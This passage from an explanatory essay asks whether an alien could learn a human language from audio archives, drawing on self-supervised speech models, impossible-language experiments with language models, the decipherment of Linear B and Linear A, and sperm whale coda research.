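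HuBERT has 12 layers, and the clustering program could use the states of any of them. Poli and colleagues picked the layer with the best ABX score on the six development languages, for which they had transcriptions. For one model, that was layer 10 in the first round of training and layer 11 in the second. For the other, it was layer 9 and then layer 12.

In their study of Dutch, de Heer Kloots and colleagues left out telephone calls and sermons because the sound quality was poor. They cut the remaining conversations and broadcasts into phrases and used only those between 2 and 15 seconds long. The table lists the main kinds of choice, with an example of each from 2026.

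| What people choose | Example | Could an alien work it out from recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency scale | Mel scale in the *DiscoPhon* HuBERT models | Roughly, by finding an efficient way to encode the sounds |
| Time between states | 20 milliseconds in the Dutch models | Yes, by measuring how quickly the sound changes |
| Which sounds are speech | Speech-detection software in *DiscoPhon* | Partly |
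| Length of each excerpt | 2 to 20 seconds in the Dutch models | Yes, from pauses and by trial |
| Number of units | 256, or the number of phonemes plus one, in *DiscoPhon* | A workable number, but probably not the number of phonemes |
| Layers to use | Six layers in GSLM2, picked with language tests | Not in the same way |

Speech can be only partly separated from the other sounds in a radio archive, such as music, applause and traffic. A clustering program could probably put most speech in one group, but the alien would still have to decide whether singing, laughter and the pips before the news belong to the language.

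The last two rows are harder because the alien has no answers to check against. It could choose the settings that best predict new recordings, but little of the information in a recording concerns language. Standard telephone audio takes 64,000 bits per second, while Kamper's small networks needed about 28 bits per second to specify the words. A model could therefore predict sound much better by learning about voices and rooms, without learning more about words.

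Predicting further ahead should help, since the exact shape of a wave is little help in predicting the sound two seconds later. The alien could also choose settings that work for its own language, if it has a spoken one. Poli and colleagues similarly chose layers with German and Swahili and used them for Basque. But speakers of all three languages have human mouths and ears, so settings are more likely to carry over between those languages than from an alien language to English.

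### An ear derived from sound

Of these choices, the frequency scale has the best evidence that a learner could make it without human help. In a 2006 study in *Nature*, Evan Smith and Michael Lewicki used a program that represented a recording as a sum of short waveforms, each with a starting time and a strength, much as a score represents music as notes. The program adjusted the shapes of the waveforms to reproduce the recordings accurately with as little information as possible.

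Smith and Lewicki trained the program on natural sounds, including animal calls, and gave it no data about ears. The waveforms it learned still closely resembled the responses physiologists had measured in cats' auditory nerves. The high-frequency waveforms also covered a wider range of frequencies than the low-frequency ones, as high-frequency nerve fibres do. Training on speech instead gave similar waveforms, which suggests that human speech is adapted to the way mammals hear.

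An alien could run such a program on its archive and get something close to the first stage of human hearing, whatever its own ears were like. The alien would not learn which differences people ignore at later stages. For example, plain p and aspirated p would still be two sounds in English, where speakers treat them as one, as well as in Thai, where they are distinct.

wav2vec 2.0 shows another way to avoid the mel scale, since it takes in the raw wave and learns its own filters. Its designers still fixed how much sound each filter covers.

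### Practice on music and noise

Human hearing evolved among many sounds besides speech, so a model trained only on speech may lack something that infants start with. Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025) tested this with wav2vec 2.0 in *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*. They trained separate models on 951 hours of audiobooks, 588 hours of music and 622 hours of everyday sounds such as traffic, and another on 900 hours divided equally among the three.

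After training, the researchers stopped the models from changing and played them sequences that went from random to regular and back to random. They hid each sound in turn and measured how badly the model predicted it. The sequences came from four experiments on people:

- the stream of invented three-syllable words that Saffran and colleagues played to infants
- sequences of 5 or 20 tones that repeat
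- groups of five tones in which the last tone sometimes breaks the pattern of the earlier groups
- ten patterns of two sounds, from simple alternation to complicated mirror images

In the stream of invented words, the models' errors dropped for the second and third syllables of each word but not for the first, which was unpredictable because the words came in random order. The models also recognised a pattern when it returned with new sounds, such as AAB followed by CCD, so they had not just memorised sequences. Like people, they did worse on more complicated patterns.

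Models trained only on speech did not develop the ability to detect such patterns. The ability emerged faster with training on music than on everyday sounds, perhaps because music is full of exact repetition. wav2vec 2.0 normally uses the sound on both sides of a gap, so it detected a repeating sequence at its first tone, before anything had repeated. Orhan and colleagues had to correct this by blocking its access to later sounds, so that it behaved like a listener.

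In *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants*, Poli, Schatz and colleagues (2024) looked for a better starting point for models that fail to follow the course of infants' learning. Here too, training on music or everyday noises made models more like human listeners. De Heer Kloots and colleagues conclude from both studies that some of the biases that help with language may have evolved for hearing in general.

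Starting with general listening is better than starting with none, but these tests involve only short patterns and single speech sounds. In the Dutch study, the model trained on everyday noises did worse than those trained on speech, so an alien would still need to listen to the language itself. An alien from a silent world could get the general practice from the music and traffic in the archive.

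### Chomsky's Martian

A learner may need the right expectations about grammar as well as good hearing. Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I* quotes a 1983 magazine interview with Chomsky about whether people could learn an alien language. He thought they could not if it violated *universal grammar*, his term for the principles that all human languages share and that he believes children are born with. He considered such a violation highly likely. People would instead have to study the language "slowly and laboriously", he said, as physicists study nature, and might need generations.

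By the same reasoning, an alien born with a different universal grammar could not pick up English as a child does, but it could study the language scientifically. Under Chomsky's argument, an alien could succeed with enough time and recordings, and it may have plenty of both.

Chomsky later imagined a Martian linguist who concludes that "there is a single human language, with differences only at the margins". If that is right, an alien with recordings in many languages could look for what the languages have in common and use that to help analyze each one. With recordings only in English, it could not separate the principles of human language from the peculiarities of English.

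Chomsky has since become more optimistic. At a 2018 symposium, Jeffrey Watumull presented an argument he had developed with Chomsky and the linguist Ian Roberts. They argue that the core of grammar is a simple operation for building phrases inside phrases without limit, and that there is one best way to do this. Evolution would then find that way anywhere, just as it separately produced very similar eyes in octopuses and vertebrates because the laws of optics favour that design. Watumull expects alien languages to have nouns, verbs and clauses.

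The octopus also supports the opposite conclusion, because its brain is organised quite differently from ours. The dispute is therefore over whether grammar is more like an eye or a brain. Eyes evolved separately more than forty times, so biologists can compare the results, but only one known species has a language with this kind of grammar. Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels, who also spoke at the symposium, were more cautious than Watumull. They expect alien languages to combine small meaningful units into larger ones, but they note that some linguists doubt that even human languages all have nouns and verbs.

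Two learners might also master the same language by different means. The linguist Philip Resnik imagined aliens that learn to produce human language by reading everything ever written, and saw no reason to expect their brains to do it the way ours do. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that such aliens would still be worth studying. In their view, language models have put linguists in roughly the position of having such aliens to study.

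### Languages that nobody speaks

Language models can be used to test whether a learner without a human brain learns human languages more easily than other languages. In 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that such models learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by distorting English text in ways that no human language resembles. The table applies some of their rules to the whole words of "She climbs the very old staircase", although most of their rules moved pieces of words.

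| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Random order, different for every sentence | "old She staircase the climbs very" |
| One fixed scrambling for all six-word sentences, another for seven-word ones, and so on | "very the She staircase old climbs" |
| Words in odd positions first, then the rest | "She the old climbs very staircase" |
| Reversal | "staircase old very the climbs She" |
| Verb ending moved four words to the right | "She climb the very old staircase S" |

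Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five times with different random starting points. Ordinary English was the easiest to predict. Random order was the hardest, followed by the fixed scramblings. Reversal made prediction harder by much less, and moving the verb ending made little difference to the overall score.

A closer test showed that the models predicted the moved ending less well than an ending placed right after the verb. But they learned the counting rule, and they tracked singular and plural much as the models trained on the natural version did.

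The researchers suspect that the models are biased towards *information locality*, which means that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. This fits the results for reversal, because a reversed sentence keeps every word beside its old neighbours. The bias comes from training a model to predict the next word and isn't specific to grammar.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They point out that a random order has no pattern to learn and that the fixed scramblings amount to a separate random language for each sentence length. They give the models' failures on these languages little weight because any learner must do badly on some data, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. They give more weight to the finding that models learned some impossible languages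 almost as easily as English.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, finds a different fault. Linguists say that human languages have rules that link distant words through phrases, but none that link them by counting. Placing an ending right after the verb requires neither, so the experiment compared a near ending with a far one. Hunter proposes moving the ending to the far side of the object. For "She climbs the staircase with great care", the two rules would give:

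- **Counting four words:** "She climb the staircase with great S care"
- **Using the phrase:** "She climb the staircase S with great care"

A learner with human preferences should find the phrase rule easier, even though the number of words between the verb and its ending varies. Kallini and Potts (2025) accept that such pairs are worth testing in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*.

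Attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed success. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that a small GPT-2 model learned the impossible languages less well, but an LSTM, an older type of network, did not show this pattern. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) distorted Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, in six ways each. The natural version was easier for the models in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, the models did at least as well on fully reversed sentences as on natural ones.

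One of their six rules only swapped the first and third words, which is a weak test because it barely changes a long sentence. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into units differently from Kallini's team and used other training settings, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the results. But a preference that disappears when such details change can't be very strong.

Model size also matters. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, gave distorted English to models of up to 14 billion parameters. Moving the verb ending four words raised perplexity, compared with the natural version, by 33 percent for GPT-2, 13 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 percent for the largest. The fixed scramblings raised it by 58, 37 and 17 percent.

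But the larger models had already trained on trillions of words of ordinary text and received only about 10 million distorted words. They were decoding a distorted version of a language they had learned. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of what a large model would learn from the distorted language alone.

The evidence about people is thinner than the debate suggests. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes a 1993 experiment on a single person, Christopher, who had an exceptional gift for languages. Researchers taught him Berber, a North African language, and Epun, an invented language with some rules thought to be impossible in human languages. He learned Berber well but struggled with those rules in Epun.

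In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults real rules of Italian and invented rules based on word position. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the adults learned both about equally well and fast, but brain scans suggested that they used different brain areas for each. This is close to Chomsky's picture of people working out an alien language by means other than those they normally use to learn language, though the adults learned far faster than he expected.

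Whether a model prefers human languages matters a great deal to scientists who want to model the child's mind. An alien, however, needs only to learn the language in its archive, so being able to learn impossible languages as well would do it no harm, provided it had enough recordings to rule them out. Bowers and Mitchell say that language models need many orders of magnitude more data than children do, and attribute this to the models' lack of human biases. If they are right, the main effect of an alien's different mind would be that it needed more hours of speech.

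### Other ears, other clocks

Some differences between an alien and a human listener are easy to remove. An alien that hears only above 20,000 Hz could use software to raise the pitch of the recordings without changing their speed. One without ears could look at spectrograms. One that processes sound more slowly could play the recordings at a hundredth of their speed, so that an average speech sound lasted about eight seconds instead of 82 milliseconds. A ten-second sentence would then take almost 17 minutes, which might strain the alien's memory, but written notes could help with that.

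The archive may also lack sounds that the alien could have heard, because many audio formats save space by discarding detail that people can't hear. This should not hide any part of the language, since speakers can't use a difference that their listeners don't notice.

Other differences between listeners affect which sounds they treat as the same, and changing the playback doesn't remove them. The human ear is largely insensitive to *phase*, the way the peaks of waves at different frequencies line up. Echoes change phase, so an alien sensitive to it might hear the same vowel as a different sound in every room. This problem doesn't show up in a spectrogram, which shows only the energy at each frequency.

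An alien could discover for itself that phase doesn't matter, because phase hardly helps predict the next word. But it would have to consider that something so obvious to its senses might be irrelevant.

Memory could have a similar effect on grammar. Kallini and Potts note that many language models have, in effect, perfect memory for long stretches of text. They suggest that limiting it might make the models favor connections between nearby words more strongly, as human languages do. Watumull thinks aliens might have larger memories than ours. Such an alien would have less reason to expect related words to be close together, and might waste effort looking for patterns that span hours of talk. It would learn from the recordings that most connections are short.

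Wrong expectations about grammar would be harder to notice, because they affect sentences the alien has not yet heard. Suppose its own language formed questions by counting words. It might then expect "Can the dog that swim will bark?" To correct this, it would need examples that distinguish its rule from the English one. At the rate that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues measured, and with ten words to a sentence, one radio station would broadcast about 19,000 such examples a year. For rarer constructions there might be only a handful, and the alien could use a wrong rule for a long time before hearing a sentence that contradicted it.

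## Lost scripts and animal calls as real test cases

People have faced problems similar to learning an unknown language from recordings. Scholars deciphered the ancient script Linear B without a bilingual text and are still working on the related Linear A. Biologists are now running speech models on sperm whale clicks without knowing whether the clicks form a language.

### Linear B: grammar before sounds

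Palace officials in Crete and mainland Greece kept accounts in Linear B on clay tablets until about 1200 BC. Archaeologists found the first large group of tablets at Knossos, on Crete, in 1900, and for half a century nobody knew what language they recorded.

The first task was to decide which marks were the same sign. Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) explains that Emmett Bennett, a graduate student working from photographs of tablets found at Pylos, established which differences in shape were variation within one sign and which distinguished two signs. This problem resembles that of the two English p's but is easier, because the scribes were aiming at a fixed set of signs. There were about 85 signs, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with a sign for every word. *Linear B Tablet from Pylos* describes the conclusion that each sign stood for a consonant plus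 a vowel. The scribes also put small strokes between words and often drew the goods they were counting.

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, looked for words that began alike and ended differently. She found several that came in three forms, now known as "Kober's triplets". The table shows two of them, using modern catalogue numbers for the signs.

| | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
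| Word A | 26-67-37-36 | 26-67-37-57 | 26-67-05 |
| Word B | 70-52-41-36 | 70-52-41-57 | 70-52-12 |

Her reasoning needed no sounds or meanings:

1. **The endings recur.** Signs 36 and 57 end both words in the same way, so they probably belong to grammatical endings, as "-ed" does in English.
2. **One sign belongs to both stem and ending.** In Word A, sign 37 changes to 05 in the third form. If the stem ends in a consonant, this sign must combine that consonant with the first vowel of the ending.
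3. **Signs in the same word share a consonant.** The stem of Word A doesn't change, so 37 and 05 start with the same consonant. So do 41 and 12 in Word B.
4. **Signs in the same form share a vowel.** Signs 37 and 41 begin the same ending, so they have the same vowel. So do 05 and 12.

Spanish written in syllables would show the same pattern. "Ga-to" and "ga-ta" are a male and a female cat, and "pe-rro" and "pe-rra" are a male and a female dog. "To" and "ta" share a consonant, and "to" and "rro" share a vowel.

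The result is a small grid:

| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant 1 | 37 | 05 |
| Consonant 2 | 41 | 12 |

Kober called her table "the beginning of a tentative phonetic pattern", which Palaima (2020) quotes from an article by Michael Ventris, the architect who finished the decipherment. The table shows which signs sound partly alike, but not what any of them sounds like. Swapping the names of the two vowels would leave all the evidence unchanged, just as swapping "fep" and "dax" did.

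### What Ventris had to assume

Ventris extended the grid to many more signs and then guessed some of their sounds. Sign 08 was very common at the start of words. The University of Cambridge explains that in a syllabic script this suggests a vowel on its own, since a vowel inside a word usually follows a consonant and is written with it in a single sign. Ventris guessed that sign 08 was "a". For sign 30, he borrowed the value "ni" from a similar sign in the script of ancient Cyprus, which scholars could already read.

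He also guessed that some words in the headings of the Knossos tablets were place names that had survived into later Greek. He looked for Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which a scribe would have to write as something like "a-mi-ni-so". According to UC San Diego's *Linear B*, only one word, 08-73-30-12, had "a" and "ni" in the right positions, so 73 was probably "mi" and 12 "so".

The grid extended these guesses to other signs. If sign 12 is "so", the signs in its row of the small grid begin with s and those in its column end in o. If "ni" belongs in the first column, the signs there end in i. Sign 41 must then be "si", sign 37 must end in i, and sign 05 must end in o. The third form of word B now ends in "so", and it proved to be "ko-no-so", or Knossos. The word's longer forms mean "Knossian", in the masculine and the feminine. Word A is another Cretan town, Lyktos.

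Greek words then began to appear, and Ventris announced on BBC radio on 1 July 1952 that the language was Greek. He had long expected it to be related to Etruscan, so he did not start by assuming Greek. But he could read the tablets only because scholars already knew the language. Relying on place names was also risky. *Linear Script B*, a 1952 edition of the Knossos tablets, accepts that there may be place names but says "their existence needs to be proved".

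Linear B spelling leaves out many consonants and uses the same signs for l and r, so a determined reader can find a Greek word to fit many groups of signs. Palaima discusses one critic of the Greek reading, Young, who argued that this looseness let Ventris and his followers sustain an illusion of decipherment.

The best evidence for Ventris's decipherment of Linear B came from a tablet he had not used. In 1953 Carl Blegen, who had excavated Pylos, tried Ventris's values on a newly cleaned tablet with drawings of pots. The word beside a three-legged pot read "ti-ri-po", like the Greek for tripod, and the words beside other pots matched their number of handles. An alien trying to work out a human language would need this kind of check, which worked here because the scribe had drawn the pots. Even so, Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, counts nearly a sixth of the script's signs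 as undeciphered.

### Linear A: sounds without a language

The Minoans of Crete used Linear A from about 1800 to 1450 BC, and Greek speakers adapted it to make Linear B. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reports that the scripts share 60 syllable signs. Scholars don't understand Linear A, but they can read much of it aloud if those signs kept their sounds in Linear B.

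Researchers can describe some of the structure of the undeciphered language written in Linear A. Minoan worshippers carved a recurring formula in this script on stone offering vessels. Thomas (2022), in *Reflections on Morphology in the Language of the Linear A Libation Formula*, points out that one word appears sometimes as "a-sa-sa-ra-me" and sometimes as "ja-sa-sa-ra-me", in the same position and with no visible reason for the difference. One suggestion is that the difference comes from a prefix meaning "to" or "in", and another is that it comes from a throat consonant that scribes wrote in two ways. Brent Davis has compared the inflection of another word to verbs in languages such as Nahuatl, which pack much of a sentence into one word. Alice Kober used alternations of this kind to study Linear B, but they don't show what a word means.

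In June 2026, Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, said that Linear A recorded an extinct Semitic language, a forerunner of Hebrew. Specialists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his work at the time. The scholar Cyrus Gordon had also argued for a Semitic language in 1957, but he did not persuade most of the field. In August, Enikos' *Ένα μινωικό μυστικό αποκαλύπτεται* (2026) reported a reading of an inscription from Mount Iouktas as evidence of an unknown ritual and a forerunner of the god Dionysus. In December, Altuntaş (2026), writing for the news site Arkeonews, described a study in which Davis gave trial sounds to all 45 signs on the Phaistos Disk, a clay disk from Crete, and found that the text could closely resemble Linear A. The article still calls Minoan a lost language.

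All such claims rest on the surviving Linear A texts, which contain only about 7,500 signs. At three signs to a word, that is at most 2,500 words, or about 15 minutes of speech at the pace of Kamper's audiobooks. A reader who is free to choose a language and adjust the spelling can match many short texts by luck, just as many bad translators pass Goldwasser's nonsense test when the sample is small. A convincing reading would have to explain texts that its author had not used, as Ventris's reading did with the tripod tablet.

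### Sperm whale clicks

Sperm whales exchange *codas*, short bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Biologists have traditionally sorted codas into types by the number of clicks and the gaps between them. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales, recorded off Dominica between 2005 and 2018. Earlier researchers had divided these codas into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues described them with four features instead:

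- **Rhythm** is the pattern of gaps relative to the length of the coda. Five evenly spaced clicks have the same rhythm whether they take 0.8 or 1.2 seconds. There are 18 rhythms.
- **Tempo** is the overall length, which clusters around five values.
- **Rubato** is a gradual lengthening or shortening over successive codas.
- **Ornamentation** is an extra click at the end, found in about 4 percent of codas.

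Whales seem to notice these features. When two whales' codas overlapped, their lengths differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for other pairs of codas of the same type. A coda with an extra click was also more likely to come just before the other whale joined in, paused or stopped.

At least 143 combinations of the features were common, nearly seven times the number of coda types (21). If all 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 combinations were possible and equally likely, each coda would carry about 9 bits, compared with 4.4 bits for 21 equally likely types. The whales' use of codas is much less varied. Maier (2026), in *Listening to the Deep*, notes that the two most common of about 22 types make up roughly two thirds of recordings. A coda's type therefore carries at most about 3 bits on average, even if the other 20 types are equally common.

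The larger problem is that the 143 combinations are differences analysts can measure, which may not be the differences that matter to whales. By the same method, an English phrase said once quickly, once slowly and once with "um" at the end would count as three different signals. People also match each other's pace in conversation without changing their words. *Evidence of social learning across symbolic cultural barriers in sperm whales* (2023) divides codas differently, by how well each gap between clicks predicts the next, and treats the result as a vocal style separate from the repertoire of coda types. Recordings alone may not settle which division matters to whales.

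### Do whales have vowels?

Gašper Beguš and colleagues trained a neural network like the one that joined "suit" and "year" to imitate codas. They then set its internal codes to extreme values to see which properties of the sound changed. The network had learned to vary the frequencies of the clicks as well as their number and timing.

Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, examined 1,214 codas from whales wearing recording tags. Some codas had one strong frequency band below 10,000 Hz, near 5,780 Hz, and others had two, near 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. The researchers named the two kinds "a" and "i" after human vowels. In about 78 percent of codas, every click was of the same kind. Both kinds occurred with the same click timing, and whales switched between them during exchanges.

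In a follow-up, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (2026), Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues found that a-codas are generally longer than i-codas, which come in short and long versions. When a click at the edge of a coda doesn't match the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda. The researchers compare this to the way neighbouring sounds overlap in human speech.

The online critique *How articulate are the whales* accepts that there are two patterns, because varying the settings of the analysis gave much the same result. But it argues that the second band is probably interference between a click and its echo inside the whale's head, and that a click of about 5 milliseconds is too short for muscles to shape. Commenters replied that a whale need only change the shape of its air sac between clicks or codas, which allows far more time. This weakens the argument about speed but doesn't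 rule out an echo. The main frequency also shifts with depth (a correlation of 0.59), as it would if pressure were squeezing the air sac, although Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues show both kinds of coda at various depths.

Even if whales control these sounds, they may not use them as words. Beguš said in Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language* that "we don't know for certain whether they carry meaning". Clans differ in their codas, so codas can at least signal which clan a whale belongs to.

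### New models and playback

*WhAM* (Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adapted a music model to generate codas. The team trained it on about 17 hours of assorted animal sounds, then on about 10,000 codas, which came to only six hours of audio. WhAM can turn a walrus call into something like a coda, but this "translation" copies the style of the sound, not any meaning. Five experts could tell its codas from real ones better than chance, though they labelled 36 percent of real codas as artificial. The team said the output might not yet be good enough to play to whales. *Music of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) found measurable differences between WhAM's codas and natural ones.

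Other researchers have used existing speech models to look for units. In *Rhythm of the Deep*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) grouped 1,952 codas with eight audio models, including HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They used 12 groups of clicks and 32 groups of codas, and they say nobody has verified that whales perceive these groups. The sound of the clicks helped distinguish codas even when their timing was known. The coda before last helped predict the next one, but stricter tests did not establish a general rule of that kind.

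Playing calls to animals can test whether they perceive such groups. An essay in Inference describes experiments by Sabrina Engesser and colleagues on chestnut-crowned babblers, an Australian bird. The birds make a flight call from two notes, A and B, and a feeding call from the sequence B, A, B. Neither note alone drew a particular response. When the researchers built a flight call from notes cut out of feeding calls, the birds still reacted to it as a flight call, so they treat the A in both calls as the same sound. A learner with only recordings struggles to establish this kind of match for the two English p's. According to the essay, however, babblers use only two of the twelve possible sequences of two or three notes and may remember each as a whole.

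A similar whale experiment would play the same click pattern with "a" and "i" frequencies and compare the whales' responses. Sharma and colleagues did no playback. They say that finding out what codas mean will require it, but warn that it could have lasting effects on a small and shrinking population.

Links between calls and behaviour provide weaker evidence, because a signal can reveal a fact without being a message about it. A breathless voice, for example, shows that someone has been running, whatever the person is saying. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that whales shorten the gaps between clicks and favour one pattern when vessels are around. In *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'* (Kemeny, 2026), David Gruber, who leads the whale research group Project CETI, says his team is starting to use codas to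 predict simple behaviours such as diving.

### Pointing and asking

Linguists can learn a language from a speaker with whom they have no common language, using a method called monolingual fieldwork. The American linguist Kenneth Pike used to demonstrate it in front of audiences, starting with objects such as leaves and sticks.

Suppose a linguist holds up a leaf and the speaker says "taku". For two leaves the speaker says "takuli", and for a stick "moru". The linguist then holds up two sticks and tries "moruli". If the speaker repeats it, the linguist can keep the guess that "-li" marks the plural. If the speaker says "morune" instead, the linguist has learned in seconds that sticks take a different ending. Two people usually attend to the same whole object, so Quine's doubt about whether a word means a rabbit or its parts seldom gets in the way.

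An archive might contain all four words, but the listener would not know when anyone was looking at two sticks and could not ask for a missing form. Kober had to hope that some scribe had written all three forms of a word. The linguist also gets corrections, which Gold's learner never does.

Interaction may help with animals too. *The Relevance of Human Whistled Languages* describes two young captive dolphins that imitated computer-generated whistles and used them in appropriate situations, such as while playing with the matching toy. This shows dolphins can link a new whistle to an object, but it doesn't reveal the units of their own whistles, which the paper describes as still unclear.

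### How close these cases come to an alien's

| Case | Worked out from the signals | Came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Linear B | Signs, inflection, which signs share a consonant or vowel | Cypriot sign values, town names, Greek |
| Linear A | A recurring formula and some alternating forms | Approximate sounds, from Linear B |
| Sperm whales | Recurring rhythms, tempos and frequency patterns | Each whale's identity, depth and movements, from photographs and tags |
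| Monolingual fieldwork | Little before the first question | Objects, answers and corrections |

Linear B is the most encouraging of these cases for an alien, because Kober recovered part of a grammar from accounts that mostly list people and goods. A radio archive has far more inflected words and far more varied sentences. But Kober worked from text that scribes had already divided into signs and words, and Bennett could identify the signs reliably. If he had misread one sign in five, he would have read only 41 percent of four-sign words correctly (0.8⁴). In a large archive, repetition could compensate for many such errors, but current speech systems have not shown that it compensates for enough of them to make Kober's method work.

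Ventris also knew the names of nearby towns and the language's later form, which he could use once he had his grid. An alien would know neither. It might know where our cities are from their lights at night, but not what we call them.

Whale research also resembles the alien's task because the researchers are studying another species with a different body. But 8,719 codas of under two seconds come to less than five hours of sound, and WhAM's six hours are hardly more. Researchers also don't know whether codas contain anything like words. If they never find a meaning for the "a" and "i" patterns, there may be none, whereas human speech has meaning even if an alien fails to find it.
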